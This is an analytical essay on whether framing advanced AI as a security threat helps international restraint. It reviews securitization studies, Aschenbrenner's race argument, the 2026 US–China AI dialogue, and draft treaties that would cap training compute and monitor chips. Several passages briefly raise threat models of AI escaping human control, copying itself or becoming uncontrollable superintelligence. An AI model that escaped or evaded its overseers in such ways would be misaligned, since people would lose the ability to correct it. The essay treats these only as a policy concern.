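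## Does presenting advanced AI as a security threat help or hinder restraint?

The diplomats who argued over autonomous weapons in November 2026 said little about survival. People debating more advanced AI constantly invoke survival, but they disagree about whose survival is at stake. Some warn that a rival state may build the most powerful systems first. This is a national securitizing move, and speakers mostly use it to justify building faster. Others warn that such systems could escape human control and endanger everyone, whoever builds them. This is a macrosecuritizing move, and speakers use it to justify slowing down or accepting common rules.

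### Who makes each claim

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) compares 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and news media. Most of the experts presented AI as a danger to humanity, while security institutions wrote mainly about adversaries. Some of the texts also proposed measures, including a programme to speed up work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

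| Speaker | Referent object | Danger | Measures proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Humanity | Extinction caused by AI | None in particular |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023–24 | Humanity | Unsafe development or use of AI | Research and international governance |
| President Biden's executive order, 2023 | National security, among others | Risks in areas such as biotechnology and infrastructure | Reports on how companies train and test large models |
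| National Security Commission on AI, 2019 | The United States | China and other adversaries | Mainly military and defence measures |
| US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024 | The United States | Competition from China | A programme like the Manhattan Project to accelerate AGI |

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies signed it, which gave the warning unusual authority, but they continued to build the technology.

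Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish threat-based securitization, in which a speaker names an enemy and calls for emergency measures, from risk-based securitization, in which officials take precautions to try to manage a lasting danger. They marked passages in each text with 30 codes and counted how often each code appeared. In the National Security Commission's report, which mentions China 696 times, "militarization" made up 10.67 per cent of the codings and "regulation" 3.34 per cent. In Biden's order, "militarization" made up 1.60 per cent and "regulation" 20.32 per cent.

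A national security commission could hardly avoid writing about adversaries, so the contrast may reflect each body's job more than a choice of framing. The researchers also chose the 25 texts themselves. Their study shows that both framings exist in the United States, but not how common each is or which one officials believed.

### Aschenbrenner's case for winning the race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, made the best-known case for the national claim in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expects superintelligence before 2030. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that it would do the work of billions of scientists and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the effect to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30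 years lost 292 soldiers and killed at least 20,000 Iraqis. He also argues that the leading country might be able to find and destroy its rival's nuclear submarines, so deterrence would no longer protect the rival.

Aschenbrenner thinks China could catch up by building power stations faster than the United States and by stealing American research. His closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, says that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "we need to not screw it up". It dismisses calls for an indefinite pause as "clearly not the way".

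He takes the danger to humanity seriously but treats it as another reason to stay ahead. Engineers might need to stop for six months at a critical moment to make sure they can control their systems. A country with a two-year lead could wait and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead would probably press on for fear of being overtaken.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments that understood the danger of advanced AI would also understand what they could gain from it, and each would fear that the other was about to break the agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this would mean that the gain from cheating is too large for any acceptable inspections to deter it. He wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else. He says it did this with nuclear weapons by offering other countries peaceful nuclear technology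 in return for not building bombs.

That history supports his argument less than he thinks, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty also depended on Soviet support. The treaty is a better precedent for two rivals jointly restraining everyone else than for one leader imposing rules on its rival.

A critic in the American law and national security publication Lawfare considers Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 too bullish and notes that he was raising money for a fund based on the same thesis. His financial interest does not refute the argument, and AI has advanced quickly since he wrote. But his case against a treaty depends heavily on the timing, because if superintelligence is decades away, governments have time to negotiate and a lead of a few months matters little.

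### Does the warning create the race?

Critics who draw on Nathan Sears's work on national securitization argue that Aschenbrenner's essays could help bring about the race they describe. By one critic's count, Aschenbrenner mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. He uses "existential" seven times, three times about the race with China and only once clearly about the danger AI poses to humanity. He says he worries most about an adversary stealing an American system that can do AI research by itself.

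The counts of what he emphasises don't establish that he is wrong. The critics mainly argue that a government that accepts his claim, and believes national survival depends on supremacy in AI, may race even when nobody is close behind. American politicians in the late 1950s feared a "missile gap" that did not exist, and the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed. The critics therefore doubt that the United States would ever use its lead to make AI safer. Its leaders would have to persuade the country to slow down just before the finish, after convincing it that losing the race would be fatal.

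The warning could also make war more likely. If Chinese leaders believed that American superintelligence would make their nuclear weapons useless, they would have a reason to attack American data centres first. Some of the critics see an opening for cooperation in this, since two governments that cannot tolerate each other's victory might both prefer that nobody builds the technology. They add that no country has superintelligence yet, whereas the United States already had the bomb when it proposed international control in 1946. But a state without a weapon can also refuse to give up building it, as the Soviet Union did.

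Several readers have defended Aschenbrenner, at least partly. They point out that even if a race is not inevitable, states may still be unable to cooperate. They also object that Sears's definition of macrosecuritization failure already includes states' failure to act, so the critics still have to show that national framing causes that failure. The atomic talks are doubtful evidence that it does, because the rivalry seems to have come before the framing.

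Much of the disagreement depends on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. Aschenbrenner considers the dangers "manageable", so a lead of a year or two could be enough to deal with them. Someone who expects the technical problem to take decades would find such a lead almost useless and a ban much more attractive.

Other readers defended the national framing on practical grounds. Before the 2024 American election, they argued that defence and intelligence officials might be the only people who could interest a Republican administration in AI risk. One of them accepted that approaching these officials would more or less inevitably lead to a government crash programme. The critics replied that national security institutions have a poor record of handling threats to humanity, and that governments can require tests and set standards through ordinary politics.

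Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons offers some support for working through national security institutions, but his advisers could call those weapons superfluous because the United States had nuclear ones. It would be much harder to persuade national security officials that superintelligence is superfluous.

### National measures that protect everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think national securitization sometimes helps. A government worried that terrorists could use AI to design a pathogen may require companies to limit what their models can do in biology, which would make other countries safer too. Even a measure aimed at a rival can make other countries safer. If the United States makes companies guard their model weights (the files that contain a trained AI system) against Chinese spies, the weights will also be harder for criminals to steal.

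They conclude that the choice of referent object matters less than which danger the speaker names and what measures follow. That suggests sorting claims about AI differently from how Sears does. A warning that AI could help someone attack the United States and a warning that China will get AI first both concern national security, but only the first gives the American government a reason to restrain its own companies.

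National measures may also make international ones easier to reach, as when the United States gave up its biological weapons before negotiating a treaty. But that restraint did not reassure the Soviet Union, and safeguards on AI models may be even harder for a rival to verify, because a company could remove them from a copy it keeps for the government.

### Does security language weaken regulation?

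Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would prefer governments to bring AI gradually into ordinary politics. Threat-based language can let officials bypass normal procedures and divert money from other needs, while risk-based language can make people feel permanently insecure and accept more surveillance. Many useful rules don't require an emergency, such as the requirement in Biden's order that developers of the largest models report on their training and test results, much as makers of medicines and aircraft report to regulators.

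They concede that AI would probably have to be securitized before a government could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. A ban would require at least as much securitization. Their argument for ordinary politics is persuasive for safety reports and testing, but it doesn't explain how governments would come to accept a ban.

In the United States, talk of an AI race has coincided with fewer rules. Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Three months later the Commerce Department cancelled Biden's AI Diffusion Rule two days before it was due to take effect, saying it would have stifled innovation. NIPP describes the administration as committed to winning a race and says it removed its predecessor's rules "in service of speed". President Trump said that "America is going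 to win it", in a speech quoted in the forum essay *Please Don't Win the AI Race*.

The cancelled rule is weaker evidence than it appears. It restricted exports of advanced chips and was partly meant to preserve the American lead, so the two administrations disagreed about how to keep that lead as well as about safety. Companies also had commercial reasons to want fewer rules, and the administration might have done what they wanted without any talk of a race.

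Some sceptics reject the claim about extinction. A 2024 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells quote, calls for regulation to address "the real risks of these applications and not fictional ones". If the sceptics are right, a campaign built on the extinction claim could distract from present harms and lead states to give up useful technology for nothing. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* calls experts "near-unanimous" in expecting extinction from an unrestrained race, which overstates their agreement.

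Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say that even the sceptical articles present humanity as the thing under threat. That seems overstated, because someone can want rules for AI, as for cars, without thinking that humanity is in danger. Support for regulation is therefore poor evidence of how widely people accept the extinction claim.

### Do governments mean the same thing by "safety"?

The American, Chinese and European governments all say they want safe AI. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) argue that these governments are regulating different things under the same name. Guo and Zhang start from the view that all three have securitized AI, and ask why the resulting rules differ so much.

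Their corpus consists of official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the European Union's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A computer moved a window of 15 words along each text, treating fixed phrases such as "high risk" as single words, and recorded which terms appeared together. Guo and Zhang measured the association between two terms x and y with normalized pointwise mutual information:

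NPMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −log p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The result is 0 if the terms appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 if they only appear together. Guo and Zhang also calculated which terms had the most connections and which were connected to other well-connected terms.

| | European Union | United States | China |
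|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected term | High risk (0.367) | Risk (0.388) | *Anquan*, which means both safety and security (0.286) |
| Terms linked to other influential terms | Conformity assessment, certification bodies | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| Closest associations with "safety" (NPMI) | Health (0.517), security (0.319) | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | Stability (0.242), testing (0.226) |

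Guo and Zhang interpret these patterns as three ways of governing AI. The European Union certifies AI as a product, the United States treats it as a system that engineers can make perform better, and China manages it as part of the social order. They call the result "structural incommensurability", meaning that the three have no common object to coordinate on, even if they sincerely want to cooperate.

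The European result is based on plenty of text, since 715 of the 975 windows that contain "health" also contain "safety". The American result seems fragile because "robustness" appears in only 15 windows, 14 of them with "safety". If the window moved one word at a time, a word used once would appear in exactly 15 windows, so the strongest American association may come from a single sentence. "Reliability" also appears in only 15 windows.

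Guo and Zhang overstate their findings when they say they undermine the realist account of competition over AI, because governments can regulate chatbots differently at home and still compete for the same military advantage. A treaty also doesn't need all its parties to share a general idea of safety. States with very different laws agreed on what counts as an anti-personnel mine because negotiators wrote a definition for that purpose. The study is more useful as a warning that two governments could promise "AI safety" in a vague agreement and mean different things by it.

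Research on how governments describe one another points more directly to rivalry. In *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026) studied government documents and strategy papers from the same three powers. They expect the race between the United States and China to intensify, and the European Union to be more of a bystander that tries to set international standards. They also suggest that governments may compete partly for status. If so, warnings about AI's power could make it more appealing. Considine fears a similar effect with nuclear weapons, where the stigma against using them can add to the prestige of having them.

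### The US–China dialogue of 2026

In September 2026, after weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter regulation, Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

The White House named its AI dialogue with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, because he dislikes the word "artificial", so the name doesn't show that both governments recognise the danger scientists describe. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report by ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' announcements, which have nearly the same wording, though the Chinese one calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both refer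 to "risks and benefits", and neither mentions extinction or a limit on what anyone may build.

The different names did not prevent the agreement, which counts against the strongest form of Guo and Zhang's argument. The names may have mattered little because the agreement required so little. An incident channel resembles the telephone and telegraph links between nuclear rivals, which make misunderstandings less likely but leave the weapons in place.

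Trump accepted the alert system but said at the same meeting that he was reluctant to add new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took a similar position on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", while the two countries went on competing. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

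National securitization therefore did not rule out all cooperation, although a strict reading of Sears might suggest that it would. But where the two aims conflicted, Trump put leadership first, as Sears would expect. The American government has accepted the claim about a race and acted on it by removing rules. Both governments have accepted only a milder version of the claim about humanity, that AI carries some shared risks, and responded with talks and a warning channel. Neither has yet taken a measure that it would normally refuse, such as admitting foreign inspectors to its data centres.

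It is also unclear how much the public alarm contributed to the deal. The two presidents made it at a summit that also covered tariffs and farm purchases, so AI may have been one item in a broader effort to improve relations. Sharing test methods would be a modest but real step, because each side could learn how the other looks for dangerous abilities without either revealing its models.

In the same week that American diplomats in Geneva opposed a binding mandate on autonomous weapons, Bessent said that Trump and Xi would take the dialogue further at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

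## How do proposed treaties against superintelligence measure up to the conditions?

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to talk about AI, but they did not agree to limit what anyone may build. Campaigners had already asked for limits. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that no country would allow. The next month, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and "strong public buy-in". Neither text explains how inspectors would recognise a breach or what governments should do about one.

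In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft treaty that covers these details in fifteen articles. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They propose a halt that could last decades and accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. In securitization theory's terms, they assume that leaders have already accepted superintelligence as a threat to humanity, and they set out the extraordinary measures that would follow.

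### What the draft would forbid

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that before a system exists, so the main limits apply to the computation used in training. Engineers count this in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

Training a new system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could still use existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times that amount, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the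 limit by mid-2025.

Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Anyone who has chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. This threshold follows from the training limits, because 16 H100s running at half their top speed perform about 16 quadrillion operations a second and so reach 10²² FLOP in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore do permitted work on its own chips but could hardly train a forbidden model.

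Governments would have 120 days to find, register and consolidate these clusters. Companies could still own them, but inspectors would watch the chips with cameras, measure their power use and rerun samples of the declared work. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Tracking is feasible for now because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them.

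The draft also bans research into better AI chips and research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later. Each could veto any decision. Members would refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty. If sanctions and diplomacy failed to stop a country from building superintelligence, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes, and the other members would promise not to treat these as aggression. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but in that time it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, it would face the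 same threat of force as any other outsider.

### The precedents

For nearly every article, Scher and colleagues cite earlier agreements or government practice.

| Article | Subject | Main precedents cited |
|---|---|---|
| I | No superintelligence anywhere | Non-Proliferation Treaty; blinding laser protocol |
| II | Definitions | None; the definition of AI comes from an American bill on whistleblowers |
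| III | Council and technical body | American–Soviet missile treaties; governing board of the IAEA |
| IV | Limits on training | 1974 limit on underground nuclear tests; Washington Naval Treaty of 1922; 1991 treaty on strategic arms (START) |
| V | Declared sites for chips | Washington Naval Treaty; START; Chemical Weapons Convention |
| VI | Tracking of chip production and sales | 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles; Cold War export controls |
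| VII | Monitoring of chip use | IAEA cameras and seals; exchange of missile-test data under START |
| VIII | Limits on research | American law on atomic secrets, 1946; biologists' voluntary limits on genetic engineering, 1975 |
| IX | Checks on researchers | A centre that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs; IAEA interviews |
| X | Intelligence and challenge inspections | 1972 treaty on missile defences; Chemical Weapons Convention |
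| XI | Disputes | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| XII | Protective Actions | Sanctions and attacks on Iran's nuclear programme; 1998 bombing of Iraq |
| XIII | Tests of permitted models | Exchange of missile-test data under START |
| XIV | Amendment and review | Non-Proliferation Treaty; biological and chemical conventions |
| XV | Withdrawal | Chemical Weapons Convention; sanctions on North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

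Scher and colleagues concede that precedents show only that states can agree to such measures, not that the measures would work for AI. Most of the precedents for limiting research do not show even that, because they are one country's secrecy laws or scientists' voluntary restraint rather than treaties between rivals. The precedents for Protective Actions are weaker still. No arms treaty authorised the attacks on Iran, and inspectors have since lost track of its enriched uranium. The bombing of Iraq in 1998 ended inspections there for four years.

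Most of the precedents come from nuclear arms control, which other writers on AI also look to for guidance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most of the analyses stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead the field, the technology changes faster than institutions do, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger.

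Hatz's main finding is that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which past mistakes to avoid, and makes ambitious plans easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered the Baruch Plan. This is persuasive, although Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, which probably left out some writers who find the analogy useless. But these uses do not help Scher and colleagues much, because they cite nuclear treaties as evidence that governments would accept similar obligations for AI, and the differences between the technologies matter a good deal for that purpose.

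### Rating the draft

The table rates the draft on conditions drawn from earlier bans. The ratings are judgements, and someone more convinced of the danger would rate the draft higher on several conditions.

| Condition | Rating | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived value | Very unfavourable | Atomic bomb, 1946 |
| Perceived harm | Extreme but disputed | Biological weapons, 1969 |
| Clarity of the line | Clear today, less so each year | 1974 limit on nuclear tests |
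| Timing | Favourable but getting worse | Blinding lasers, 1995 |
| Ability to comply | Good for companies, poor for research | Poison gas |
| Verification | Good for large data centres, poor for small ones | Nuclear plants |
| States needed | Two to begin with, eventually nearly all | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Existing stigma | Weak | Poison, before 1899 |

### Value and danger

Governments have never banned anything from which they expected as much as some now expect from superintelligence. Its military value is uncertain. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the claim that the first country to build it could dominate all others. They point out that to do this, the country would also have to reduce its rivals' ability to retaliate to a tolerable level, which requires many difficult technical conditions to hold at once. But they add that foreign governments may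 fear such dominance whether or not it is possible, and a treaty's prospects depend on what governments believe.

The atomic bomb in 1946 is the closest comparison. A ban on superintelligence has the advantage that no country would have to give up an arsenal, but the disadvantage that AI has uses across the whole economy, whereas a bomb is only a weapon. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would forgo benefits and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but reply that people could keep using current systems and that the treaty would allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. This would reduce the losses but not eliminate them, because many of the expected benefits come from general systems better than today's. Officials would also have to decide when improvements to a medical model had turned it into a more capable general one.

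Supporters of a ban can argue that a superintelligence nobody can control is worth nothing to its owner. If leaders believed this, superintelligence would seem less like nuclear weapons and more like biological weapons, which Nixon's advisers considered too unpredictable to be useful. But Nixon had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and the Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons ban anyway, which weakens the comparison. A government that did not believe the warning, or thought its own engineers could learn to control a superintelligence, would still see great value in building one.

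Experts disagree about the danger. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Most put it lower. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance would be unacceptable, since regulators of nuclear power act on risks hundreds of times smaller. The arithmetic is right, but nuclear engineers can base their estimates on how often pumps and valves fail, while the figures for AI are opinions about something that has never happened. A finance minister could reasonably ask for better evidence before giving up a large source of growth. Supporters of a ban may struggle to provide it, because the most convincing evidence might be a disaster.

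### The line and the timing

The 1974 limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests capped the size of the explosion. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is just as specific, but the ability it allows would grow as training methods improve. Researchers have been improving them so quickly that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, in a little over four years, developers could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what takes 10²⁶ today. A single advance can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

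This is why the draft restricts research, which its drafters call "controversial and normally a bad idea". The head of the technical body could also lower the limits immediately for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would have to approve the change. But with lower limits, inspectors would have to find smaller clusters of chips, and there are many more of those.

Schelling's contrast between "no gas" and "some gas" applies here. "No superintelligence" is an obvious place to stop, but governments would have to enforce a rule that allows "some training". They could argue indefinitely about how much is safe, and each would know that the other's researchers might have found a way to get more capability from less training.

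Like the blinding laser protocol, which states adopted before any army had deployed the weapon, the draft would ban superintelligence before anyone has built it. But the laser ban allowed other military lasers, while the draft would halt the development of general systems that companies already sell to millions of people. Delay also makes the ban harder to design. Scher and colleagues assume, as of August 2025, that existing AI cannot do much to help build superintelligence, so inspectors need to control mainly training rather than everyday use. They write that if models can do a substantial part of AI research themselves, a treaty would also have to control what people use them for, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

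### Compliance and inspection

A government could comply with the training limits by giving orders to a fairly small number of companies. The ban on poison gas had a similar advantage, because commanders control the supply. Ideas are harder to control. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, and that perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main conferences, and millions know the basics. The treaty would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a small group trying a new approach on ordinary computers could still escape notice.

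Large data centres would be easier to find, because they use so much electricity that intelligence agencies can probably detect any with 10,000 H100s or more. Scher and colleagues are unsure about centres with 1,000, and think finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The limit of 16 H100s is therefore well below the size they are confident of detecting. The limit is also on performance, so more people could afford a cluster that exceeds it as computing gets cheaper. To slow this down, the draft would ban research into better AI chips and let the Executive Council cap production, at a further cost to the economy.

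Nuclear inspections are the obvious model for AI inspections, because nuclear plants also make a dangerous product from a scarce input. Hatz reports that the comparison is limited, because chips give off no radiation that would help inspectors find them and anyone can copy a trained model once it is released. Mauricio Baker, a researcher covered in Hatz's review, is more hopeful. He thinks states could reduce the problem to a level they have managed with nuclear weapons if they concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance.

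Armies and intelligence agencies also own large clusters of chips and will not want foreign inspectors near them. The draft allows less physical access at these sites and more automated monitoring. This eases the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, but the sites where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project get the lightest inspections. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant monitors inside the chips will eventually replace many visits. They cite an estimate that developing monitors able to withstand a hostile government would take two to five years.

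The weakest part of the inspection system is that the Executive Council must approve challenge inspections by consensus. Any member can request an inspection of a suspected site, but as long as the council consists of the United States and China, each can block an inspection of its own territory. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) notes that a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters cite as their model, cannot refuse a challenge inspection. The paper also uses New START to show what can happen when two rivals have to run a treaty by consensus. The treaty's dispute commission stopped meeting after October 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

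### Members and stigma

Only two countries would have to agree at first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped development alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without restraining others, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also depended on two superpowers, but it let them keep their arsenals, while the proposed treaty would require the United States and China to stop their own companies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived the emergence of four more nuclear-armed states, but the proposed treaty could not survive one such failure, because Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence could be fatal.

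That explains why the proposed treaties include the use of force. The threat might work against a small country, but against the United States or China it would risk a nuclear war, so the treaty would be hardest to enforce against the two countries most able to build superintelligence. The threat could also be abused, because a member could act on "credible evidence" before the council had reviewed it. The American and British governments thought they had credible evidence of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq in 2003, and they were wrong.

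AI carries little stigma for campaigners to build on. The bans on gas drew on an old aversion to poison, but people use AI every day. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) finds it plausible that the public in the United States and Britain would support limits on AI development, but notes that there is little data on public opinion in most countries.

Critics also fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This reply is hard to reconcile with their main argument that nobody is on course to control one. Their better answer is that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and can limit new powers by law, although people accept emergency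 powers more easily if they know when those powers will end.

### When would the ban end?

Finke examined earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defences, the climate and the ozone layer. None specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly regulate how a dissatisfied member can leave. Many contain an "extraordinary events" clause like the one in the nuclear ban. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 under such a clause. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many governments still do not recognise its withdrawal.

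For simplicity, Finke assumes a treaty that limits only the computation used in training, so AI would keep improving through better methods. He then considers seven kinds of condition for raising the limit and grades them by four standards: whether they track the danger, how easily members can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether they have worked before. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it would expire whether or not AI had become safer. Companies that expected the ban to lapse could also use the time to prepare to race.

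Finke gives only one condition, progress in safety, a high grade for tracking the danger, but nobody has agreed on how to measure it. In one of his examples, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty body that had relied on the earlier result would have raised the limit too soon.

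Finke therefore recommends postponing the question. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He borrows the idea from the ozone treaties, in which states committed to research in 1985 and to binding limits in 1987, but he puts the limits first.

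Finke's treaty would let a member leave with four months' notice, so that members can respond if an outsider starts to catch up. But four months is about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a large data centre, and the same clause would let the United States or China prepare in secret and then leave with a head start. Scher and colleagues would require a departing member to give 12 months' notice and surrender chips. Their treaty has no end date, but they suggest lifting the ban once researchers have been solving alignment problems for years and experts agree that the methods work.

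The two proposals differ most in what happens if governments disagree. Finke's allows the limits to lapse, which favours whoever wants to resume development, while the draft requires both the United States and China to approve any relaxation, which favours whoever wants to continue the ban. A government that doubts the danger would be much more willing to sign Finke's treaty, but one convinced of it would see little point in a treaty that might expire before the problem is solved.

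### Narrower prohibitions

Governments could instead prohibit particular abilities. Finke mentions AI that can copy itself without human help, carry out cyberattacks on its own or do a large share of today's intellectual work. Such bans would target the danger more directly than a limit on operations, and would not need revising as methods improved. But no test can yet reliably detect these abilities if a developer wants to hide them. Testing also requires a system that is at least partly trained, and by then the forbidden ability may already exist.

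Prohibiting particular uses is easier. The European Union's AI Act already bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Scher and colleagues suggest a gradual route to their treaty, in which the United States and China would first promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. This resembles the Geneva Protocol, which in practice was also only a promise not to use the banned weapons first. Governments would give up little, the harm is easy to explain, and victims would notice a violation, though they might struggle to prove who was responsible.

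For military AI, the scholars in Hatz's review likewise tend to favour limits on specific, well-defined capabilities over broad bans. These narrower rules do better than the draft treaty on most of the conditions. However, a ban on uses assumes that somebody controls the system and can choose not to misuse it, so it would do nothing about a system that nobody controls, the danger that worries Scher and colleagues most.

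Their later stages include secure channels between American and Chinese officials, advance notice of large training runs and finally negotiations on the ban. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 fits the early part of this sequence, and an exchange of testing methods would too. Neither government has proposed the later part. Finke reports that in January 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would favour slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Support from American chemical manufacturers helped the Chemical Weapons Convention, and support from AI companies could help a treaty on AI. But the chemical companies could go on selling nearly everything they made, whereas a ban on more capable general AI would stop the leading AI companies from developing their main product.
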